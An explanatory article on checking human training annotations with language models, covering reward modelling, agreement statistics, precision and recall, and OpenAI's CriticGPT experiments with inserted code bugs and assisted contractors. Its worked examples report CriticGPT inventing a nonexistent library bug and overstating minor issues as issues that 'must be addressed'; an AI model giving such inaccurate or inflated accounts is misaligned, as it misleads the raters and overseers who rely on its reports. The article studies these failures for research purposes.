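# Using language models to check human annotations

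## How human training data are made and checked

Human training data are the labels, ratings, comparisons, critiques and written examples that people produce to train machine-learning systems. Each of these items is an annotation, and a person paid to produce them is an annotator. Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude buy annotations in bulk, often through specialist vendors. Some annotations are wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) lists fatigue, inattention, thin guidelines and the subjectivity of many tasks among the causes, and notes that experts make errors too. Vendors and their customers have long checked for bad work, and they now also use language models to do this, the same kind of system that the annotations help to train. A language model used this way is called a checking model.

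### What annotators produce

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned only to continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties.

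Annotators write good answers, and the model is trained to imitate them. Writing good answers is slow, and people find it much harder than telling a good answer from a bad one, so annotators also spend a great deal of time judging answers that models have written.

Annotators may score each answer separately or compare two answers to the same prompt. For HelpSteer2, a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, about 1,000 annotators in the United States scored every answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a later NVIDIA dataset, for which annotators compared pairs of answers. They chose among six options running from "Response 1 is much better" to the reverse, or declared neither answer valid, and gave a reason in 10 to 50 words.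 More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions produced about 40,000 comparisons. They could search the web but could not use language models.

Comparing answers reveals differences that scores miss. When two answers in HelpSteer2 had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, according to Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

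A newer product is the rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers to one prompt. In Lambert's example, a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The rubric's hard rules require, among other things, exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. Its softer principles cover clarity and style. A language model then grades answers against the rubric. People can write rubrics by hand, but in the recipes Lambert reproduces, a language model drafts them.

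### From judgements to a reward model

People cannot grade the millions of answers a chatbot writes during training, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to stand in for the human judge. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between its answers and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

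The usual reward model rests on a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

Equal scores give each option a probability of 0.5, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring option 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −ln of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice.

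Suppose the reward model already scores A two points above B, correctly. If the annotator picks A, the penalty is 0.13. If the annotator picks B by mistake, the penalty is 2.13, and the push on the scores is about seven times as strong, in the wrong direction. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but mistakes that many annotators share do not, and the chatbot is then trained towards them. Lambert gives a taste for long answers and for flattery as examples of biases that can pass from the data into the finished model.

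There is some evidence that careful annotation improves reward models. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same base, Llama 3 70B, on different datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs where the better answer is known. The model trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer, scored 66.1%, while the one trained on HelpSteer2, which had at least three, scored 88.8%. HelpSteer2 also contained answers from stronger models, so the improvement can't be attributed to annotation alone.

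### The older checks and their gaps

Published datasets contain many errors even after checking. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects estimates of 6.1% wrong labels in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for recognising names in text; 23.9% in TACRED, which covers relations between entities; and up to 30% in GoEmotions, which labels emotions.

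The most common defence is to have several people label the same item and take the majority view. This removes isolated mistakes, but it also outvotes an annotator who noticed something the rest missed, and it fails when most of them misread the guidelines in the same way. Repetition does help to expose people who are not trying. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, used crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk who had approval ratings of at least 98% and had completed 1,000 or more tasks. Agreement in the first two batches was still well below the level expected from the pilot work. The researchers read the submissions and found that several prolific workers were labelling at random or by a fixed pattern, without reading the posts. Approval ratings had not exposed these workers because many employers on the platform avoid rejecting bad work for fear of poor reviews.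 The researchers then removed workers who seldom matched the majority, a method that works only while careless workers are a minority.

Inter-annotator agreement measures how consistently different annotators label the same items. Raw percentages are misleading because annotators can agree by chance. For example, two annotators who each pass 90% of answers without reading them would be expected to agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. If those two annotators agreed on 85% of items, their kappa would be only 0.17.

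Filtering the data can raise kappa without improving any annotator's judgements. In the raw comparisons for HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was 0.489, on a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues then kept the three closest judgements of each pair and dropped the pairs where even those three lay more than two points apart. When four annotators answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, for instance, this removed the −3 and then the whole pair, because −1 and 3 are four points apart. Kappa rose to 0.843, and dropping the pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878. Such filtering is sensible if the aim is a clean training signal, but the final figure describes only the remaining data, and a discarded outlier may have been the one correct judgement. Klie and colleagues point out that, in general, agreement shows a repeatable process but cannot by itself show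 that the labels are correct. Agreement is also of little use for written answers, since two people who write good replies to the same prompt will write different ones.

Another approach is to mix in test items whose answers are already known. The label treated as correct is called a gold label, and annotators who get too many test items wrong are retrained or lose the work. Among the roughly 300 dataset papers with human annotation that Klie and colleagues examined, 156 reported agreement and only 28 reported test items. Good test items are expensive, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers learn to recognise them when a small pool is reused. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) acknowledges that workers can also share the answers with one another. Open-ended writing may have no single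 known answer, and *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) observes that such tasks may need manual checks afterwards. Test items also measure how reliable an annotator is, without identifying which of that person's other submissions are wrong.

The remaining check is for a senior reviewer to read a sample, but samples tend to be too small. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculated the margin of error for a batch of 1,000 items with a true error rate of 5%. The margin is about four percentage points either way after 100 inspections, and still 2.75 points after 200. A reviewer who inspects 100 items would on average see five of the batch's 50 errors and miss the other 45. Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing that can reduce the number of inspections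 needed to accept or reject a whole batch by up to half, though it does not find the individual errors either.

Most of these checks also come late. Lambert describes a typical preference-data contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with much of the early material thrown away. A misunderstanding that an audit finds in week three has already spoiled two deliveries.

### Where a checking model comes in

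A language model can read every submission, including written ones, against the full guidelines and within seconds. What its flags are good for depends on when they arrive. (A flag is the checking model's signal that a particular item may be wrong.)

A language model can flag possible mistakes in the labelling tool while the annotator is still working, so that the annotator can fix them before submitting. Uber's data-labelling business runs live checks like this. A false flag at this stage interrupts someone who was right and may lead them to change a correct answer. After submission, the model can screen the work for a reviewer, who decides whether to accept it, correct it or send it back. A false flag then mainly wastes the reviewer's time. A model can also check the labels after a dataset is finished, perhaps years later. By then the original annotators have usually gone, so someone else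 must decide each case or drop the item. Nahum and colleagues checked finished datasets with four language models and had experts re-examine the items on which the models disagreed with the recorded label.

A model can check either the annotation or the answer being annotated. Suppose a chatbot writes a date calculator that fails on 29 February, and an annotator gives it five out of five. A checking model could review the annotation and assess whether the score fits the guidelines. It could instead review the chatbot's code and point out the bug, so that the annotator knows about it when grading. A checking model that comments on specific faults in an answer is called a critic. One example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find bugs in code.

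With a critic model, annotators may see the model's opinion before forming their own. If the model is wrong, there may be no independent human judgment to compare it with. Over-reliance means accepting the model's verdict when it is wrong and the rater would have done better alone. Google DeepMind has run experiments on how often raters do this.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

An invented example shows how to score a checking model. Annotators hand in 1,000 submissions, of which 100 are faulty. The checking model flags 90 of the faulty submissions and 90 of the 900 sound ones.

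| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real faults that the model flags, here 90 out of 100, or 0.9. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real fault, here 90 out of 180, or 0.5. Half the flags are false even though the model wrongly flags only one sound submission in ten, because sound submissions are much more common than faulty ones. If annotators improved until only 20 of the 1,000 submissions were faulty, the same model would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag 98 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in six would point to a real fault.

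Accuracy alone does not show any of this. In the table, the model judges 900 of the 1,000 submissions correctly, the same number it would get right by flagging none.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and ranges from 0 to 1. Here it is 0.64. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, though users rarely do. A model with precision 0.9 and recall 0.5 has the same F1, but it would catch only 50 of the 100 faults and raise about six false alarms instead of 90.

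Whether false flags are tolerable depends on who receives them. A reviewer who reads the 180 flagged submissions finds 90 faults, compared with 18 in a random sample of the same size, so the false flags should be acceptable. But an annotator who gets 90 false warnings may stop reading warnings altogether. Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues (2026) report in *RE-AD* that, in a test on artificial conversations with planted errors, Uber's system had a recall of 0.876 but a precision of only 0.402 on subjective rules such as keeping a professional tone. In live use, Uber shows its flags as suggestions that annotators can dismiss.

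Recall is also difficult to compute because somebody must know about all 100 faults. Researchers plant errors themselves, as Uber did, or pay experts to establish gold labels, and the recall figure is only as reliable as those errors or labels.

### What to ask of each case

A system that uses a language model to check annotations should first be judged on whether it finds more errors than older checks would for the same human effort. Precision and recall provide most of the information needed to judge this.

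Detection rates show little about whether people judge better with the checker than without it. A model can flag 90 out of 100 faults and still make the final annotations worse if annotators dismiss its correct flags and accept its false ones. Testing this requires comparing annotators who have the checker with annotators who do not, and with the checker working alone.

The errors that survive checking may differ in kind from those the model catches. Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data is that human judgements are noisy with little bias, while model judgements have little noise and more bias. The ten faults that the invented checker missed could be unrelated slips, or they could be a shared error, the same mistake repeated ten times, which the checking model also makes and therefore does not flag. In that case, running the same model again would probably miss all ten again.

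## How OpenAI trained a model to find bugs in code answers

In June 2024 OpenAI announced CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that looks for bugs in ChatGPT's code. OpenAI pays contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers for RLHF. In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler and harder for the contractors to spot. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT and compared it with the contractors.

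CriticGPT belongs to an earlier generation of models and checked only short, self-contained answers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that it shaped OpenAI's later code reviewer but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes that the CriticGPT research had already tested a critic on naturally occurring bugs and shown that a critic that raises more issues also raises more false ones.

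### An earlier attempt with summaries

Two years before CriticGPT, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to criticise summaries of stories and articles by imitating critiques that people had written (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). They then asked annotators to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Annotators who saw eight of the model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws than those who saw none.

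A longer list of flaws could just mean that people were accepting bad suggestions, so Saunders and colleagues also used summaries in which the writers had hidden a flaw. Annotators found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The writers judged 73% of the unassisted critiques and 71% of the assisted ones valid, so annotators with assistance found more flaws without a noticeably higher share of invalid critiques.

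OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary, so they did not badly need a machine's help. McAleese and colleagues moved to code, which is harder to check, and replaced imitation with RLHF, so that the critic could in principle learn to write better critiques than the contractors would.

### Inserting the bugs

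McAleese and colleagues started with questions and answers from OpenAI's RLHF data. They selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. A contractor then added a subtle bug to the code, a step the researchers call tampering.

In one illustration, a user wants a function that makes a list of n empty lists. ChatGPT's answer, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, is correct. The contractor changes it to `[[]] * n`, which prints the same thing. But the new version repeats one list n times, so adding an item to any of the lists adds it to all of them. The contractor then writes an explanation of the bug, as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.

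Contractors also had to make the bug hard to find. They ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and checked that at least one critique missed the bug. If the critic kept finding it, they tried a trickier one. The critic was at first ChatGPT with a suitable prompt, and later an early CriticGPT. OpenAI did not enforce the rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to find.

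The rule removes bugs that the critic finds almost every time, but lets through many that it usually finds. If the critic catches a particular bug 80% of the time, there is about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one of three independent attempts misses it and the bug passes.

Edited code might also carry traces of the editing that a critic could learn to spot without understanding the bug. To test this, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered code from other code. Small models did poorly, and accuracy improved smoothly with size, which suggests the edits left no trace that was easy to spot.

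Saunders and colleagues had found that models were better at recognising flawed summaries than at explaining the flaws. With code, surprisingly, the critics often succeeded where the classifiers failed. They still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong.

### From rankings to a trained critic

After inserting a bug, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including:

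- whether it pointed out the inserted bug
- whether it missed any other clear and severe problem
- whether it contained a nitpick
- whether it contained a fake problem
- how good it was overall, compared with the other three

The form did not show where each critique came from, though contractors could presumably recognise their own words. They typically rated their own descriptions higher than independent raters did, but they occasionally found a model's critique more helpful. OpenAI checked this work with an older method, in which more experienced reviewers re-examined random tasks, covering 14% of the median contractor's output.

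McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model on the overall rankings and as much of ChatGPT's ordinary preference data as their computing budget allowed. They then used the reward model to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning. CriticGPT started from the same partly trained model as the version of ChatGPT used for comparison and received less training after that.

The dataset was fairly small. Its total and average lengths imply about 7,300 answers with inserted bugs, each with three model critiques, and about 5,700 unmodified answers with four. (That is a slimmer lead for the altered answers than the "large majority" of the training data that McAleese and colleagues describe.)

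### The reasons for using inserted bugs

OpenAI could have had contractors rate critiques of real ChatGPT code, which it had plenty of, but many real answers contain no serious fault and so teach a critic little about finding one. If an answer does have a fault, a contractor who has not noticed it cannot mark a critique down for missing it. A critique may also make an obscure claim that the contractor cannot verify. In both cases, style is likely to sway the ranking, and the reward model then learns to reward style.

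Contractors who know about a bug in advance can at least check whether each critique mentions it. They agreed with one another more on this question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when the code contained an inserted bug that had been described to them.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics using only comparisons on unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. They suspect this is because disagreements among contractors led to a poor reward model. GPT-4 graded this experiment instead of the contractors, so the evidence is weaker than for the main results, but the gap was large.

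Inserting flaws could also work for tasks that are much harder to grade than short Python functions. Leike (2024), the former head of the team, points out in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the version with an added flaw is most likely worse than the original, so the two answers can be ranked without knowing how good the original was.

### Searching for a better critique

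Reinforcement learning led the critic to raise fewer false issues than ChatGPT, but its critiques could be less comprehensive on naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search step, Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs each time the critic reviews an answer.

A critique is a series of highlights, which are passages quoted from the code, each with a comment on what is wrong. The search starts by adding the marker that opens a highlight, so the model has to quote part of the code and comment on it. The model writes four critiques from this opening. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two. It then adds the marker again to both, which forces the model to raise another issue, and the model writes four continuations of each.

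The first round yields four critiques and each of the next three yields eight, because there are now two starting points. With n continuations from each starting point, k critiques kept after each round and d rounds, the total is

n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28.

The search considers all 28, including the short ones from the early rounds, and picks the critique with the highest value of

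reward score + length modifier × number of highlights.

Suppose a critique with two highlights has a reward score of 1.5 and one with four highlights has a score of 1.0. With a length modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.4, so the shorter critique is chosen. With a modifier of 0.4, they are 2.3 and 2.6, so the longer one is chosen. The choice changes at 0.25, where the two extra highlights exactly offset the lower reward score.

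A higher modifier produces longer critiques, which are more likely to mention the real bug but also more likely to include a false or trivial complaint, so recall rises and precision falls. The reward score limits the padding, since a critique full of weak complaints should score badly. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, averaging two, three, four and five highlights, and used the one that averaged four for most of their results. Users can change the setting without retraining the critic.

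OpenAI does not know which setting is best for training ChatGPT, because collecting separate ratings and training a separate model at each setting was too expensive. OpenAI also ran the same search on ChatGPT, using the critic's reward model. ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive but never reached the precision that CriticGPT could, so the search alone does not account for CriticGPT's performance.

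### A worked example

One published example involves a security flaw. The user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code converts the requested path to an absolute path, then uses `startswith()` to check that it begins with `/safedir`.

The check on that line is insecure, as CriticGPT's comment states. `startswith()` compares characters without regard to where a directory name ends, so a file in `/safedir_private` would pass even though it is in a different directory. The comment also mentions symlinks, which are file system entries that redirect to another location. A symlink inside `/safedir` could lead to a file anywhere on the machine. CriticGPT recommends `os.path.commonpath`, which compares whole directory names, or "a more robust method". Using `commonpath` would fix the first problem but not the second, since it does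 not follow symlinks either.

A contractor might easily read past the `startswith()` line. After seeing the comment, they can confirm the flaw by trying a single path.

CriticGPT made two more comments on the same code. The first was that the function opens files only for reading, which "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions". The user had not asked to write to the files, and read-only access is the safer default. The second was that printing error messages could reveal sensitive details. That would matter on a public web server, but it matters little in a short function like this. The critique ended by saying that "these issues must be addressed". McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the severity of these two issues.

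On a strict count, one comment in three pointed to a serious fault. The critique as a whole would still count as catching the bug, so the contractors scored nitpicks and fake problems separately.

Another published example includes an invented bug. The code encrypts a message but discards the authentication tag, which a recipient needs to tell whether somebody has altered the message. CriticGPT caught this, but it also complained that the code imported the pycryptodome library under the name `Crypto`, claiming that the library's preferred name was `Cryptodome`. Pycryptodome does use `Crypto`, and `Cryptodome` belongs to a sister package. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on this code is a hallucinated bug, without saying which, and it appears to be this one. Such an error is hard for a contractor to catch because it sounds like specialist knowledge.

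### The critic against the contractors

To compare its models with people, OpenAI asked contractors to review code and write their own critiques. The contractors came from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one.

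CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ChatGPT with only a prompt. On code with inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

The lead was smaller on naturally occurring bugs, where raters preferred CriticGPT to the contractors in 62.8% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues give a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1%. A 95% interval would be roughly 58% to 67%, still clearly above 50%. CriticGPT's win rate against ChatGPT on these bugs was almost identical at 62.7%, which OpenAI's announcement reports as 63%.

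How often people prefer a model's critiques depends on more than how well it finds bugs. Leike calls the comparison with ChatGPT "somewhat unfair" because the contractors had specific instructions on what a critique should look like, and ChatGPT did not follow them exactly. CriticGPT had learned from contractors who applied those instructions.

McAleese and colleagues also estimated how much a larger model would help. They trained critics of many sizes, the smallest with about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute (the computation spent on the first and largest stage of training). Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs, and critic training reduced the misses further. Extending ChatGPT's trend line suggests that a model without critic training would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT, even when CriticGPT doesn't use the search step. This is a rough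 extrapolation, and Leike adds that it is based on the same kind of bugs that CriticGPT had trained on, where "of course" it would do well. It shows that the contractors' data was very valuable for finding inserted bugs, but the data could save much less compute on natural bugs.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than the contractors did. It did so less often than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues describe its rate as "still quite high".

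McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques and give three reasons why experienced programmers did so poorly even with 50 minutes per task, starting with the most important. The contractors made fewer comments when they worked without a model's help. They sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. Some of the inserted bugs were also very hard to find.

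Part of the gap may have come from how the contractors approached the job, since a reviewer who stops after one or two comments has fewer chances to mention the inserted bug than a critic that averages four. Contractors might have caught more if OpenAI had required longer reviews, although they would probably have raised more false issues too. McAleese and colleagues are confident that some people could outperform the models. They chose these contractors as representative of the people who produce OpenAI's training data, and the contractors are the right comparison for that work.

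### Inserted and naturally occurring bugs

A critic for real annotation work has to find the mistakes that chatbots make on their own. McAleese and colleagues tested this on code from ChatGPT's training pipeline. An earlier contractor had given each piece of code a low score and described a clear problem with it. Contractors found these natural bugs less severe and easier to catch than the inserted ones.

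People had already noticed every natural bug in this test set, so it is missing the bugs that people overlook, which are the ones a critic would be most useful for. The inserted bugs partly fill this gap because they are subtle, but they include only bugs that contractors thought of inserting.

Training on inserted bugs carried over to natural ones. For a fairer comparison, McAleese and colleagues trained a version of ChatGPT on a scale similar to CriticGPT's. Even without the search step, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version on natural bugs. But compared with the full version of ChatGPT, CriticGPT did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that the contractors rarely inserted, so contractors who relied on it would have received no warning about those errors. The search step improved results on both kinds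 of bug.

Later studies with other models have found that artificial bugs can make a model look better at checking code than it is. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) used twelve models to review hardware designs, and compared how often they missed real bugs, which language models had written, and artificial bugs in the same designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). An artificial bug of this sort might be a single swapped operator, while code containing a language model's own bug looks right throughout.

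*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a far larger drop in software review, where F1 fell by 92%, from 0.847 to 0.066, on real bugs alone. The study's artificial bugs had a median length of five lines and followed well-known patterns.

These artificial bugs were much cruder than OpenAI's. CriticGPT's contractors tried to make their bugs subtle and tested them against a critic, so the same drop may not occur. Still, Leike warns that it is "quite difficult" to make inserted flaws natural. McAleese and colleagues propose training models to insert the bugs, hoping the results would look more like a model's own errors. In *BugPilot* (2025), researchers instead had coding agents add features to existing software and collected the bugs the agents introduced by accident. These bugs were more varied than deliberately inserted ones and harder for current agents to handle.

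*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) provides some evidence on bugs that human reviewers miss. It tested code-review agents on proposed changes to real software. Reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and the other half were discovered only afterwards. Claude Opus 5, limited to its top five findings, covered 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. A test set containing only bugs that people had caught, like CriticGPT's set of naturally occurring bugs, would have shown only the higher figure.

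## What OpenAI's trainers gained from the critic

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help its contractors, so McAleese and colleagues also tested contractors working with it. These contractors wrote their critiques in a form already filled in with CriticGPT's critique. They could keep, reword or delete each comment and add new ones. Other contractors then compared the results with critiques from people and models working alone, without knowing who or what had written each one. Nobody rated their own work.

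### Starting from a pre-filled critique

On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred critiques written with CriticGPT's help to unaided ones in 60.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. CriticGPT alone scored 62.8% against unaided contractors. The 69% confidence interval for assisted contractors, 58.0% to 62.8%, overlaps with CriticGPT's, so the data don't show which is better, but they make a large gain from adding a person unlikely. OpenAI announced that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time", which is a generous description of how often raters preferred one critique to another.

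Contractors working with CriticGPT mainly removed its bad comments. Raters called a critique comprehensive if it included every clear and severe problem. Critiques written with CriticGPT's help met this standard much more often than the contractors' unaided critiques, and about as often as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than the unaided ones. The teams of contractors and CriticGPT combined completeness and accuracy better than CriticGPT alone did at any length setting.

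McAleese and colleagues also counted what contractors did with the pre-filled comments. The contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them. They reworded comments less often and seldom added their own.

Deleting comments can raise a critique's precision but not its recall, so the assisted critiques must have got most of their completeness from CriticGPT. This fits with the teams being no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone.

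The contractors may have added few comments because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. A contractor given four comments may focus on checking those and read the rest of the code less carefully. Or the contractors may have had little to add. They made fewer comments when they worked alone, and CriticGPT may already have listed most of what they would have noticed.

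The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because no group wrote its own critique before seeing CriticGPT's. If anchoring occurred, it would matter most for the kinds of error that CriticGPT had learned to leave out, some of which an unaided contractor might have found.

It is also hard to know how many of the deletions were right. The raters who judged whether a critique contained a fake problem came from the same pool as the people who deleted comments, and they agreed with each other less on that question than on whether a critique mentioned a known bug. Both groups could mistake a true but obscure comment for a fake problem. Trębacz, who worked on CriticGPT and later on OpenAI's code reviewer, said in a talk that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge a review comment on code they did not maintain.

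OpenAI acknowledged that trainers also made the opposite mistake, sometimes mislabelling answers after seeing bugs that the model had invented. It did not say how often this happened.

### The audit of "flawless" answers

Contractors in the RLHF pipeline mostly rate answers, so auditing old ratings is closer to their ordinary work. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without its search step, on a large subset of the ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, although CriticGPT had been trained to criticise code.

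Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of cases, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise, other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique and gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

The fourfold difference does not mean that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. The 6% refers to "flawless" answers in general, while the 24% refers only to answers that CriticGPT had criticised. The reviewers behind the 24% had also read the criticism. The higher figure therefore mixes three effects:

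- CriticGPT may have picked out answers that any second reviewer would have marked down.
- It may have pointed out real faults that an unaided reviewer would have missed.
- Reviewers may have believed it when it was wrong.

How much each effect matters depends partly on how many answers CriticGPT criticised, which McAleese and colleagues do not report. Out of 1,000 "flawless" answers, unaided second reviewers would mark down about 60. If CriticGPT criticised 250 of the 1,000, reviewers would mark down 24% of those, which is also 60. These could be the same 60 answers, in which case the critiques would have revealed nothing new but reduced the number of answers to read by three-quarters.

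If CriticGPT instead criticised 800 answers, reviewers would mark down 192, at least 130 more than without critiques. Sorting could not explain the increase, which would have to come from faults that reviewers noticed only because of the critique, or from reviewers accepting false criticism.

Using CriticGPT only to choose which answers to review would still be useful. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen "flawless" answers could expect to mark down six, compared with 24 if CriticGPT had criticised all 100. McAleese and colleagues could raise that number further by starting with the critiques that their reward model scored highest, which were more likely to identify a real problem and less likely to contain an invented one.

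About three-quarters of the criticised answers kept their rating or lost little, so reviewers did not accept every critique. They may still have deferred to the critic on some of the remaining quarter. OpenAI could have measured this by giving the same answers to reviewers who had not seen the critiques, then asking experts to settle disagreements between the two groups. Without that step, the "hundreds of errors" that McAleese and colleagues report finding in the training data rest on the judgement of reviewers who had just read critiques arguing that the answers were wrong.

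### Choosing the program that works

McAleese and colleagues also ran experiments in which they could check contractors' judgements against a known answer. They used programming-competition problems that come with test suites. For each problem, they generated many solutions with ChatGPT and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and could not run the code. Some also saw a model's critique of each solution.

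The results were "broadly negative". Contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. The critiques raised accuracy slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation. They needed a very large number of attempts to find pairs that would confuse a contractor, but they gave the critic only one attempt at each solution, and it usually could not find the bug. The critic was also an early version without the search step, and they did not test it with much more computation. Today's models would probably do far better on problems of that difficulty.

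The result still matters for interpreting the other experiments, in which raters judged critiques and the researchers assumed that a better critique would lead to a better rating. Here they measured the decision and found no clear improvement. The ban on running code may have contributed. In the `/safedir` example, a contractor could confirm CriticGPT's warning by trying one path. A rater who can't run code has to follow the whole argument, and on a hard competition problem that may take as much skill as finding the bug.

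### The test OpenAI did not run

OpenAI wanted better ratings in order to train better models. The most direct test would be to train one model on ratings from contractors with a critic, train another on ratings from contractors without one, and compare the code the two models write. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal evaluation but say it was too expensive. They instead assumed that if contractors caught more bugs, their ratings would train a better model.

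They give one reason why that might be false: a critic can remove some human biases while introducing consistent ones of its own. A later OpenAI paper, *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), warns that reward models trained on large, noisy datasets can pick up labelling artifacts and unintended biases. If contractors had learned from CriticGPT to penalize harmless coding choices, for instance, their critiques might still look thorough, but a reward model could learn to penalize those choices too.

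### From rating answers to reviewing code

In June 2024 OpenAI said it was beginning to bring models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling pipeline. By December 2025 Trębacz and colleagues were describing a successor that reviews proposed software changes for the developers who will have to maintain them. They write that CriticGPT was unsuitable for this kind of code review because it was built for simpler tasks. They do not say whether critics ever became a routine part of labelling.

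The new reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a developer submits a pull request (proposed changes to a codebase), the reviewer reads it and comments on possible bugs. Most earlier tools were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. They were fast, but they could miss a change that looked fine by itself and broke something in another file.

Trębacz and colleagues let the reviewer look through the whole repository and run code. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Extra training for code review improved the results further. By October 2025 the system was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every pull request inside the company.

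### When a comment is worth showing

Trębacz and colleagues weigh the expected benefit of showing a comment against its costs:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The developer pays the cost of verification whether the comment is right or wrong. A false alarm does further damage, for instance by prompting a needless change. If S is the cost saved, V the cost of verification and F the cost of a false alarm, a comment is worth showing when

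P(correct) > (V + F) / (S + F).

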